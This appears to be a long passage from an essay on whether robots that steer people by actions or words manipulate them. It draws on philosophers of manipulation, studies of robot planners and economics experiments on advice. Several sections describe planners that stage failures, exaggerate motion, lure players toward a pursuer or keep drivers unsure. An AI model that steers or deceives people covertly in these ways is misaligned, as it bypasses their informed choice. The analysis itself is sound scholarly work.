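An influencer can also change a person's situation without changing their information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward makes a police officer think he is about to kill himself. The officer brings him in and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in this way.

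The political scientist William Riker called the second technique "structuring the world so you can win". His examples come from politics, such as adding an amendment to a bill in order to sink it. Claudia Mills distinguishes changing the external features of someone's choice from changing something in the person, and she reserves the word "manipulation" for some of the objectionable influences on the person. By that standard, the malingerer manipulated only the officer.

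The man didn't bypass the psychiatrist's reasoning in any of these senses. She knew what he was doing, thought about it, and had a real reason under the rules to admit him. But she can still complain that he used those rules to make her do something she didn't want to do. A robot's partner could make a similar complaint if the robot always parked itself so that the table could only go one way. So showing that an arrangement leaves someone's reasoning intact doesn't show that it is acceptable.

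The line between changing the person and changing the situation is hard to draw. In Shakespeare's play, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious of his wife. He only moves an object, but this works by giving Othello a false belief. Irving's threat to end his friendship with Tonya changes her options, since she can no longer refuse him and keep the friendship. Noggle points out that the threat seems to interfere with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief does with Othello's, even though Mills's test would seem to put the two tactics on opposite sides of the line.

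It may be more useful to ask whether an arrangement changes the person's options or gives a false impression of them. Suppose the robot puts a heavy chair on the anticlockwise side of the room. That way is now harder, and the person can see that it is. Suppose instead that the robot sticks down the tape that movers use to mark a route they have checked, although nobody has checked this one. The person follows the tape for a sensible reason, but wrongly believes the route has been checked. The robot only moved an object in both cases, but the chair is like the hospital's rules and the tape is like the handkerchief.

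The half-turned table belongs with the chair, because clockwise really is the shorter way round. It would no longer belong there if the two carriers had come to treat the starting angle as a sign of a safe exit and the robot then set the angle to suit itself. Some robots stage failures as a way of teaching, and how to classify these likewise depends on whether the failure would have happened if the robot hadn't arranged it.

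### Sound arguments and hidden plans

People can misuse true reasons as well, which weakens the case that robots should explain themselves in words and give such reasons.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation does not always bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. By rational capacities he means the abilities to reason logically, weigh options against one's values, adjust to new information and act on the result. He considers several versions of the view that it always does and offers a counterexample to each.

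If manipulation has to bypass these capacities completely, then a politician who quotes Scripture he doesn't believe isn't manipulating religious voters, because he depends on them to infer that he shares their values. Perhaps manipulation has to interfere with someone's reasoning instead. But a doctor can exploit a bias a patient already has by quoting a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate. Perhaps, then, manipulation has to prevent a person from acting sensibly given their own beliefs and values. Gorin's next case is Jacques, who thinks life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and takes his own life.

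One could answer that James exploited Jacques's mistaken view of what makes life worth living, so Gorin's final cases involve no such mistake. Suppose I plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then I have to leave the country, and I never tell the lie. Gorin thinks I was manipulating you all along, even though you believed true things for good reasons. A manipulator cares whether a reason will work, and good reasons often work better than bad ones.

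I wasn't necessarily manipulating you during those two months, though. You could say I was only preparing to, just as a burglar who studies a house hasn't yet broken in. The example also fits the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, as long as hiding the purpose is enough, because you didn't know about my plan. But checking each argument separately wouldn't reveal the problem. This is especially relevant to an agent that works with the same person for months, because a long record of accurate explanations would make a false one believable.

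### Leaving something out

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses a more ordinary misuse of true reasons. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against it. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to do so.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something. She sincerely believes it is true and justified. She knows a true fact that Bob might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves the fact out because she fears it would mislead him. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

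In Keeling's example of withheld evidence, by contrast, the fact ought to change the other person's mind. Anna thinks her fact would change Bob's mind but shouldn't, so she can tell herself that she is protecting him from a mistake. A robot might do the same by telling a person about its sensor but not about the step down behind them, because people tend to worry too much about steps.

Breakey objects that Anna selects Bob's evidence without his agreement, treats him as someone who can't weigh it, and takes over a decision that was his to make. The method also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it wouldn't work if Bob knew about it. It may not improve Bob's beliefs much either, because he could abandon his new opinion as soon as he came across the missing fact. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that pieces of evidence interact in complicated ways, so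 hiding one to correct a single belief can distort others. For example, a person who doesn't know about the step may choose the right direction but walk too fast.

Leaving out a fact is not always rational manipulation. Anna may not have time to mention everything, or she may know that Bob has already heard the fact. People also expect salespeople and lawyers to present one side. Omission becomes a problem when someone appears to be giving a full and frank account, as persuaders usually like to do. Breakey mentions a friend who sells cars. You might expect the friend to tell you what is wrong with a particular car, while the friend assumes you know not to expect that from a salesperson.

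This means that using words can sometimes wrong a person in a way that silently arranging things doesn't. A robot that explains the turn seems to be giving a full account, as a tilted table does not, so the listener may stop looking for other considerations. Breakey also thinks that rational manipulation is harder to resist than jingles or attractive models in advertisements. A shopper who notices the jingle can pause and think about the product, but thinking harder doesn't help Bob much if the evidence he needs is missing.

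### Explanations nobody asked for

Even a complete and honest explanation can be objectionable. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), Tsai argues that giving someone reasons, even excellent ones, can be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. The persuader may doubt the other person's ability to recognize or weigh reasons about their own good.

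The sentence about the sensor is fairly safe from this charge, because it concerns something the robot needs and the person couldn't have known. A robot that explained the benefits of bending your knees before every lift would be more open to it. The relationship also matters. Tsai notes in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that hearing an official say that Americans should save more money is quite unlike hearing your in-law say that you should. But he also thinks that shared history and trust can make interference acceptable between friends that would be wrong from a stranger.

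Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that rational persuasion can be objectionable, but thinks that when it is, this is because it goes against the person's will. On this view, it matters a great deal whether the person lifting the table has asked the robot to stop explaining. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve what they know or believe.

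Galley replies that Tsai's examples are objectionable because of things other than the giving of reasons, and argues that keeping quiet can be paternalistic. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the relevant arguments ready but says nothing because he thinks she can't weigh them properly. Galley thinks David's silence treats her as someone to manage rather than reason with.

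Galley's argument is limited to moral and political beliefs, but designers would show much the same attitude as David if they made a robot steer silently because they thought its users too dim to follow an explanation. They would not if they chose silence because a lift takes four seconds and everybody is concentrating. Distrust can motivate both speaking and staying silent, so neither reliably shows respect.

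### Using someone's reasoning against them

James's arguments and Iago's handkerchief both work because the victim can reason. This fact is central to Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation as exploiting reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Renzo thinks that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, aiming to make them fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason.

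Renzo connects this with Kant's principle that we shouldn't treat people merely as means. Reasoning is central to what Kant valued in people, and the manipulator uses it as a tool. Renzo applies this to well-meaning manipulators too. Someone who tricks you into reaching your own goal has adopted your happiness as an end, but hasn't left you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

The main challenge to this account is to say which reasons a manipulator leads people away from. They might be reasons that apply to someone whether or not she knows about them, or reasons she has in light of her beliefs. They might also be moral reasons, or reasons of self-interest.

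In the half-turned table example, the person turns the table clockwise to save effort, but the most important reason for going clockwise is the sensor. If that is the reason that counts, the robot has got the person to do the right thing for the wrong reason, which can be manipulation on Renzo's account. If the reasons that count are the ones the person is aware of, saving effort is a good reason and the person has responded to it well.

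One possible answer is to count whatever the person would care about if they knew the facts. By that standard, the robot could set the angle without leading anyone astray, since the person would presumably want to save effort and get the table through the door. It would lead them astray if it also hid the step. This standard seems to work for tables, though it would be harder to apply where people's values are in dispute.

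Other philosophers look at the influencer instead. In a paper written after the one about sound arguments, Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Michael Klenk, influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. A robot that would turn the table the other way if its sensor were on the other side is tracking a reason. But the person still can't see that reason, so the robot could count as manipulative on Klenk's account and not on Gorin's.

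### Does the channel matter, or only the content?

One way to argue that content matters more than channel is to vary one while holding the other fixed. A robot that stages a collision to get out of carrying the heavy end could plant the same false belief by saying "I can't see from that side", and it would be strange to condemn the robot for the sentence but excuse it for the collision. The moral verdict does change if the channel stays the same and the robot says something false about its sensor instead of something true, or uses tape to mark a route it hasn't checked instead of one it has.

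The best argument that the channel matters is that nobody can be sure in advance that the content is right. The robot's designers may be wrong about the sensor, or may not know about the step. A person who hears a claim can reply "there's a step behind me" before anyone gets hurt. If the claim is false, someone may also be held responsible for it. These benefits exist even when the robot is honest, so content can't be all that matters.

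But this is an argument for being able to reply, and words don't guarantee that. Galley describes a persuader who gives reasons and then says, in effect, "stop arguing and just think about what I've said". A robot that plays a recorded explanation and keeps turning the table also gives the person no chance to reply. If a robot instead tugs lightly, waits, and lets go when the person pulls back, the person can refuse even though the robot has said nothing. They still wouldn't know about the sensor, so they might be refusing because they lack a fact the robot could have told them.

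## How steering agents model the people they steer

A robot that pulls on one end of a table while a person holds the other has to decide how long to pull before giving way. Roboticists treat this as a planning problem. Designers give the robot a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the robot looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. Because that total depends partly on what the person does, the robot also needs a model of how the person will respond to each action it might take.

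### Choosing actions for their effect on a person

Sagheb and colleagues give a general form of the problem that covers many earlier systems:

choose *a* to maximise R(*s*, *a*, g(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the starting situation, *a* is a sequence of robot actions, g(*s*, *a*) is the person's predicted response to those actions, and R is the robot's total reward. The robot controls only *a*, but the person's response depends on *a*. A search for the best actions will therefore find ones that work by changing what the person does, even if nobody programmed the robot to influence anyone. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this an underactuated system, meaning one with parts that the controller can move only indirectly, such as a load swinging on a crane's cable.

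Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence doesn't specify why the person's behaviour changes, so it could cover both a robot that explains its sensor to the person and one that shoves them.

Researchers have filled in the prediction g in two main ways. Some assume that the person maximises a reward of their own. In one driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, the designers rewarded an autonomous car for slowing a human driver down without a collision, and the car's planner modelled the driver as trying to make progress without crashing. Pulling out in front of the driver then works, because braking becomes the driver's best option. The driver in this model reasons well, but the car has changed the options, much as a robot would by putting a heavy chair on one side of the room. If real drivers are like this, the car is exploiting their reasoning rather than bypassing it in the no-input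 sense, since it uses their caution about collisions to slow them down.

Other researchers summarise the person with a hidden quantity, such as how aggressively they drive, and predict how it will affect the person's behaviour. The planner in the table-carrying study works this way.

### When to insist and when to give way

Nikolaidis and colleagues use a bounded-memory adaptation model. It assumes a set of modes, each a complete way of doing the task that specifies what both carriers do at each point. Turning the table clockwise is one mode and turning it anticlockwise is another. At each step the person follows one mode and observes which one the robot is following. If the two differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The memory is "bounded" because the person judges the robot's mode only from the last few steps.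 The person in this model therefore works out what the robot is doing, but not why.

The robot can see the table and the moves, but it can't see α. It therefore spreads its belief over several possible values and updates that belief whenever the two carriers disagree. A person who refuses to switch makes the low values more likely. In earlier work the researchers started the robot with equal belief in every value, which would give these figures:

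| Adaptability (α) | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average α | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The 2017 study replaced the equal starting beliefs with estimates from real participants, calculated by dividing the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements.

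The robot then has to decide whether insisting is worth it. Nikolaidis and colleagues set the reward at 20 for the better way of carrying the table and 15 for the worse way, and they discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. They solve the full problem approximately by computer. A much simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows what drives the answer. Suppose the robot knows α and has two choices: it can yield at once and collect 15, or it can insist until the person switches and then collect 20. Each refusal costs a step, so whatever is still to come is worth only 0.9 as much. If V is the value of insisting, then

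V = 20α + 0.9(1 − α)V, which gives V = 20α / (1 − 0.9(1 − α))

With α at 0.5, insisting is worth 18.2, so the robot should insist. With α at 0.2, it is worth 14.3, so the robot should yield. The break-even α is about 0.23. The same threshold applies to a robot that is unsure of α and uses its average belief, so the robot in the table above would insist at the start, insist again after one refusal, and yield after the second.

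This calculation includes only the person's chance of switching, which can be the same for someone who has guessed the reason and someone who is tired of pushing. The two would probably behave differently later. The first might turn a sofa the right way the next day without any pushing, while the second would not have learned which way to turn it.

The model also treats a refusal only as evidence about the person's adaptability. If someone refuses to turn clockwise because there is a step behind them, the planner lowers its estimate of α. It can't switch to rating anticlockwise as the better direction, because the designers fixed the rewards in advance. They made the robot give way to stubborn people because some participants in pilot studies wanted to do the task their own way and lost trust in a robot that never adapted.

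A robot can use words, and even give reasons, while its planner treats them as another way to change what a person does. Nikolaidis and colleagues added speech to the planner by giving each person a second number, compliance, which is the probability that they follow a spoken command. The planner treats the sentence "I think I know the best way of doing the task" as something that may raise α, by an amount the researchers estimated from participants. It could treat a sentence about the sensor the same way, and whether that sentence was true would matter only if it affected how many people switched.

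### Failing on purpose

Some planners represent more of what the person believes. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table with a robot arm over three rounds. The person put cups in a blue bin while the robot could pick up two bottles. The robot had two limitations that the person didn't know about. It couldn't tell where a green bin was, so it might knock that bin into the blue one and send the blue one off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while it was full of water. The team scored a point for each object in the bins at the end of a round:

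| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In this model, the person responds as well as they can given what they believe about the robot. Each time the robot tries an action, the person has a chance of learning its true scores, which the researchers set at 90%. If the robot does nothing for three rounds, the team gets 6 points. If it goes for both bottles from the start, it should score nothing in the first round, but the person will probably then empty the bottle and move the bin. That plan is worth about 7.6 points by the table's figures. So the robot attempts a lift that its planner predicts will fail, because of what the person will learn from the failure.

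The researchers tested two planners on 60 people. The first assumed that people learn only from what they have seen, and the second assumed that any failure would teach them about all the robot's limitations. The second planner began with the nearer bottle because knocking over the bin was a less serious mistake, on the assumption that the person would then work out that the other bottle was too heavy. In one version of the experiment, six out of ten people didn't. Teams with the first planner scored 42% higher than teams with the second when the robot had to guess whether the person had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter told it.

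This is some evidence that people were responding to reasons. Most of them rightly didn't conclude from seeing a bin fall that a bottle was too heavy. But people didn't learn from the robot's actions alone. When the lift failed, the experimenter told them that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explained how torque relates to distance and force. In the version where the robot had to guess, 73% of those who had seen it fail to lift the far bottle emptied the bottle in the next round, and everyone did so by the third. The experiment can't show how many would have worked this out if the arm had stopped moving and no one had explained why.

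The robot's staged failure is mostly honest evidence, because the bottle really was too heavy and the robot would also have failed if it had tried to lift it by mistake. But people could wrongly think the robot was trying to succeed. They might then conclude that it can't predict its own limits and stop trusting it with anything heavy. This is a smaller deception than if a robot that can see perfectly well staged a bump against the door frame, because that would mislead people about what the robot can do.

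The planner in the bottle experiment couldn't gain from that kind of deception, because its model assumes people can learn only true scores. If the model also allowed people to learn something false, the same search would select actions that taught it whenever doing so earned more reward.

### Exaggerating in order to teach

A person using an unfamiliar robot arm has some idea of how it will move and revises that idea as they watch it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that tracks these changes. It represents the person's internal model of the arm as a set of numbers, such as how strongly the arm responds to a command and how far it drifts to one side. Each new observation changes the numbers according to a learning rule. Nobody knows what rule people use, so the researchers trained a neural network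 to approximate it from recordings of 12 people learning to control an arm alone.

In the teaching version, the robot loses reward for any gap between the person's internal model and the truth, and for departing from the person's commands. This gives the robot an incentive to make the person's beliefs more accurate, whereas the table-carrying planner doesn't consider accuracy.

Ten people then steered the arm around four goals in a diamond pattern by pointing a finger at a webcam, while the software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person used one arm that taught them and one that didn't, with different drifts. The teaching arm carried out an even blend of the person's command and the robot's own. At first it exaggerated the drift, and people's commands ended up closer to the ideal ones than when they learned alone. Yet they didn't report that the arm was easier to control or that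 they understood it better. Tian and colleagues suggest that about a minute with each arm was too little time for people to notice the difference.

People may still have reasoned their way to the improvement. Someone can see the arm drift left and decide to aim further right without knowing that they are doing better than they would have done alone. The hidden sense of bypassing fits better, because in the planner's model the person believes that the robot adds no movement and that all the drift comes from the arm's physics. If they knew that the robot was adding some of it, they could allow for that, and the exaggeration might work less well. This is the designers' assumption about people, and finding out whether participants noticed the robot's contribution would require asking them.

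The exaggerated drift is also less honest than the failed lift, since the arm wouldn't have drifted that far by itself. It is a misleading sample, but it leaves the person with a more accurate belief. Language teachers do something similar when they overpronounce a vowel, but their pupils usually know the teacher is exaggerating.

### Strategies inferred from the robot's own score

Other planners don't need anyone to specify what the person is thinking about. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) assumes that the person has a strategy in each encounter and a rule for changing it before the next one, and that the robot can observe neither. One neural network compresses the last few encounters into a short list of numbers, which stands for the person's current strategy. A second network predicts the robot's rewards from that list and the robot's movements, and the researchers train the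 two together. The "strategy" is therefore whatever summary of the past best predicts the robot's rewards. It may correspond to a plan that the person would recognise, but nothing in the training requires this.

In the user study, a robot pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table and a person stacked them. The robot's reward depended on the person building one particular tower, and nobody told the 18 participants which one. Within 35 rounds, the robot learned to space the blocks so that people tended to build that tower. An earlier method often left the blocks at similar distances, and people built more or less random towers.

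In one way this is a clear case of hidden steering, because people were building towards a target they hadn't been told about. But the researchers had told them to build by particular rules, such as from the top down, so that different people would behave differently. The participants had no reason of their own to prefer one tower to another, so the robot can't have led them away from such a reason.

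The game of tag in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) is a better test. In it, 22 people took turns hiding on a circle from a virtual pursuer that used an extended version of the same method. The pursuer began every round in the upper half of the circle, so hiding there put the player at a disadvantage. After thousands of rounds, people were hiding in the upper half more often against this pursuer than against one with an older method, although the researchers hadn't programmed it to lure anyone. Over the whole study, it also caught people 37% more often than the pursuer with the older method did.

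The players could see where the pursuer had finished each round and could work out where to go next. If they did, their reasoning helped to bring them within reach, so the pursuer would have exploited it rather than bypassed it in the no-input sense. We can't tell from their positions alone how much they thought about each move. The game setting also matters, because people playing tag expect their opponent to try to outwit them, while co-workers on a production line, the setting Parekh and Losey have in mind, don't expect that of each other. In a second study, where a robot and a person built matching towers, they gave the robot extra reward when the person took the block that was easiest for the robot to reach.

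### Is the planner indifferent to reasons?

A planner that chooses actions purely for their effect will give people good reasons when those work best and use other means when they don't. Some philosophers see this as close to what defines manipulation. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. But the table-carrying planner doesn't quite fit that description, because it has no representation of good and bad reasons and so can't knowingly present a bad one as good.

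Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* fits better because it depends on what the influencer neglects. A method of influence reveals reasons if it helps someone recognise a reason they have to do something and do it for that reason. Klenk argues that influencers are manipulating unless their method reveals reasons to the other person and they are disposed to choose a different one if it didn't. He writes that manipulators treat people like "automatons who sometimes happen to 'run on' reasons". One of his examples is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment.

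It is hard to say whether the politician would have switched to bad arguments if they had worked just as well, but one can check this for a planner by reading its formula. Suppose a robot demonstrates the turn, and the demonstration happens to show people why the robot should face the door. If the demonstration had not shown them why but had still got the same proportion of people to switch, the calculation would have come out the same. The robot would have made the same choice, so it fails Klenk's second test.

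This doesn't count against silent moves as such. Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, so a demonstration can too. It also doesn't make every robot with such a planner manipulative. Designers could restrict the robot to honest demonstrations and true statements because these reveal reasons, and then let it pick whichever works best. The planner would still be indifferent to whether its moves reveal reasons, but the designers would have cared about this when they chose its options. Klenk's test may also be too strict, since someone who says "my sensor must face the door" only because saying so is the quickest way to get the table moving has still told you what you needed to know.

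People may still reason about why a robot is steering them, even if its planner takes no account of their reasoning. In the table-carrying study, one participant who worked with the robot that gave commands guessed that it wanted the table turned because "it wanted to see the doorway". That was the right reason, although the robot hadn't given it and the planner's model of the person didn't represent it. Another participant, given the same kind of command, attributed it to the robot's personality, saying the robot "wanted to be in control".

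People can also infer a good deal from behaviour without words. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that people who watched artificial agents learn drew conclusions about the agents' goals, knowledge, decision-making and way of learning. But it is easier to interpret a robot while watching it than while carrying a table with it.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

It shows that a person may be reasoning well even when the planner ignores their reasoning. But it doesn't answer Klenk's objection, which is about how the influencer chooses a method. Ignoring that reasoning can also matter later. If people at the end of a shift start giving in faster to a shove than to a demonstration, the planner will switch to shoving.

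A model can predict people accurately and still be wrong about what they are thinking. Tian and colleagues point out that if their model leaves out a bias that people have, the neural network will adjust its other parameters to compensate. Its predictions may then look good even though its account of the person is wrong, and the robot may influence people in ways nobody intended.

### Newer models and the price of influence

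Most of these planners date from 2017 to 2023. The 2025 framework by Sagheb and colleagues also allows the way a person's strategy shifts in response to the robot to change with experience. They added this because drivers learn to anticipate a car that keeps influencing them. The framework can model someone who yields to an aggressive car for a week and then stops, without having to represent why they stopped.

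Some newer systems do model what people believe. Ghose and colleagues (2026) mention planners that infer people's strategies using "theory-of-mind approaches", which attribute mental states to others. The lane-merging system by Mun and colleagues tracks a belief that bears on whether the driver should make room. Its model therefore treats the driver as someone who responds to evidence, even when the system uses its estimate of that belief to keep the driver unsure. A planner can set out to mislead people only if it models their beliefs and not just their chance of switching, so a more realistic model of people's reasoning also makes that reasoning easier to exploit.

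Penalising a robot for overriding people can encourage the unwanted influence that designers meant to prevent. Tian and colleagues simulated a person who is about to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with as little intervention as possible. It got no reward for changing the person's mind, but it still pushed hard early on to change their goal, because it could then intervene less later.

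A designer could penalise influence directly instead. Sagheb and colleagues mention several ways to measure it, such as checking whether people behave differently when the robot isn't there. But telling people the truth about the robot's sensor changes their behaviour at least as much as shoving does, so this penalty would discourage both. To discourage only shoving, the designer would have to make the reward depend on why people changed their behaviour. For example, the designer might reward the robot only if people kept turning the table clockwise after it stopped pushing, and went back to anticlockwise when they learned that its sensor had moved to the other side.

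## Experiments between people: following advice and copying actions

People may respond differently to actions and words, even though a planner can treat them as two ways of getting the same result. Comparing them fairly is hard because words usually carry more information than actions. Economists have avoided this problem by having people play games against each other for small sums of money, in which words and actions can carry the same information.

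### Eight numbers and one letter

Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, seated eight people at separate computers and had them take turns in a random order. For each person, the computer drew a private number between -10 and 10, with every value equally likely. People had to guess whether the eight numbers added up to more than zero (A) or less than zero (B), and they earned $2 if they ended up with the correct answer.

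Before seeing their own number, each person learned either the action (A or B) or the advice (also just A or B) of the person just before them, depending on the version of the experiment. They then set a cutoff. If their number turned out to be above the cutoff, the computer chose A for them, and otherwise it chose B.

The cutoff shows how much weight someone gives to the person before them. The first person knows only their own number, so they should set a cutoff of zero. If they then end up with A, their number is 5 on average. The second person should therefore set a cutoff of -5, because any number above that makes the expected total positive. Later players should give even more weight to the person before them, since that person's choice also reflects the earlier ones. The third person's cutoff should be 6.25 away from zero, and the eighth person's 8.2.

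In the advice version, people sent a letter to the next person after the computer had recorded their own action. They earned another $1 if the next person got it right, so they had good reason to be helpful. In theory, their best advice is to do what they did themselves, so a letter should be exactly as informative as an action. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone advises at random and nobody listens, but people didn't play it.

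| What people saw | Leaned the same way | Leaned the other way | Set a cutoff of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just the letter of advice | 74.1% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Just the action | 44.2% | 39.2% | 16.6% |
| Both, in agreement | 84.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Both, in conflict | 60.2% (with the advice) | 24.1% (with the action) | 15.7% |

People followed advice far more often than they copied actions. When they did either, they relied on the advice or the action to about the same degree, so the difference was entirely in how often they did so.

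Following the advice when it conflicted with the action may have been sensible, because the advice may have reflected the adviser's second thoughts. Advisers contradicted their own action about one time in six, mostly when they had set an extreme cutoff and then drawn a number close to it. For example, an adviser might set a cutoff of 8 and draw a 7. The computer records B, but 7 is a high number, so the adviser regrets it and advises A.

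The main comparison is also open to doubt because people gave advice after seeing their number, but their action followed from a cutoff they had set beforehand. Others may have trusted the advice only because it was better informed. To check, Çelen and colleagues ran a version with no advice and no cutoffs. Each person saw their own number and the previous person's action, then picked A or B, so actions were now based on the same information as the advice had been. When their own number favored the other choice, people copied the previous person only 46.5% of the time.

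The researchers compare this 46.5% with the 44.2% for actions and the 74.1% for advice, and conclude that timing doesn't explain the difference. The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, though. Someone with a -9 should usually overrule a predecessor who chose A. By the theoretical cutoffs, perfect players would copy in only about 71% of these conflicts, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. The accuracy figures are better evidence. People made the right choice, given the information available, 63.2% of the time in the new version and 62.5% in the original action version, compared with 72.0% with advice alone and 76.8% with both advice and actions.

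The new version still left one other difference, because advisers earned money if the next person was right and nobody in the action versions did. People who received a letter knew that the sender was trying to help them, much as Mr X has to see Grice's drawing as an attempt to inform him. An action in this game wasn't addressed to anybody. Çelen and colleagues call their result "truly puzzling". They suggest that giving advice makes people think twice, and that others listen because they know this, but they didn't test the idea.

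### Independence and good use of evidence

People who saw only actions relied more on their own judgement. In earlier work, Çelen and Kariv had found that the rule "follow your own number" predicted their choices better than the textbook rule for combining evidence. On one reading of these figures, someone worried about bypassing might favour actions, since people mostly do what they are told but still make up their own minds when they watch a move.

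But the previous person's choice was real evidence about the total, and people made better use of it when it came as advice. Those who received advice came closer to the theoretical optimum and earned more money. On this reading, advice helped people reason about evidence that they underused when they saw only the action.

Independence and good use of evidence are different marks of reasoning. In this experiment, people who relied more on their own judgment made worse use of the evidence, because the person before them was worth listening to. If that person had been guessing, the people who ignored them would have done better. So to tell which of the two, advice or actions, engages people's reasoning, we need to know how good the advice was as well as how much more often people followed it.

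The people who saw only actions weren't simply being independent, either. Someone who ignores the previous person should set a cutoff of zero, which people did only 16.6% of the time. In 39.2% of cases they leaned against the previous person's choice, as though seeing that person choose A were a reason to choose B. They may have distrusted strangers' judgement or may not have thought it through, but neither explanation gives much reason to favour making up your own mind.

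Following advice doesn't prove that someone is reasoning well, though. The advice was a single letter with no reason given, much like the robot's command to "rotate clockwise". A thoughtful person would follow it because the adviser knew something and wanted to help, and an obedient person would follow it because it was an instruction. Nearly all the advice in this game was sincere, so both would have behaved the same way.

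There is some evidence that people want more than to be told what to do. In *On the informational content of advice*, Nyarko, Schotter and Sopher (2005) had students choose repeatedly between a safe return of 5 and a gamble that paid 10 or nothing. Newcomers, who would play only once, then bid significantly more for the raw results these "experts" had seen than for the experts' recommendations. This makes sense, because people can work out a recommendation from the results but can't recover the results from a recommendation to invest. The newcomers' preference also fits with the finding about the eight numbers, where people chose between two conclusions, an action and a letter, and weren't offered the evidence behind either.

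### When the sender has a reason to lie

Giving some speakers a motive to mislead is one way to test whether listeners think about what they hear or simply obey. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), a draft of a paper published in 2002, compares words with actions in three well-known games. In each game, two people simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each point they score is worth a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

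| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 70 each | 10 for the cooperator, 55 for the defector | 55 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70 each | 10 for the cooperator, 80 for the defector | 40 each |
| Chicken | 70 each | 50 for the cooperator, 80 for the defector | 40 each |

Students played each game ten times, with a new partner each time. In the message version, one member of each pair told the other what they intended to choose, but could choose differently. In the observation version, one member saw what the other had done in the previous round, with a different partner. A control group played without messages or observation.

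The researchers measured efficiency on a scale from 0, the lowest total the pair could score between them, to 1, the highest:

| Game | Neither | Message | Past action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Duffy and Feltovich had predicted this pattern from how credible a message is in each game. They judged credibility by two conditions from the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to act on it once the other person believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the other person to believe it only when it's true.

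In Stag Hunt, a promise to cooperate meets both conditions. If your partner believes you and cooperates, you do best by cooperating too. If you were planning to defect, you'd get 55 whatever your partner did, so you'd gain nothing by lying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same promise meets neither condition, because you do better by defecting whatever your partner does, and better still if they believed you. In Chicken, the promise meets only the first condition, because you would keep it if your partner responded by defecting, but you'd rather they cooperated.

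People's later choices broadly matched this. Messages were true 89% of the time in Stag Hunt, 63% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 54% in Chicken. Past actions predicted the next choice more consistently across the games, matching it 80%, 72% and 67% of the time.

The individual comparisons are weaker than the overall pattern. Each version had only three or four sessions, and most of the gaps between messages and past actions were not statistically significant. Chicken was an exception to the pattern, because messages were better than past actions at getting one player to give way to the other, even though total winnings were slightly lower.

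After a promise to cooperate, 98% of listeners cooperated in Stag Hunt and only 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs explain much of that difference, so it does not by itself show that listeners discounted words when speakers had a motive to lie. Someone who believes the promise should cooperate in Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they would earn more by defecting whether they believed it or not. The half who cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma were being generous and may not have been gullible.

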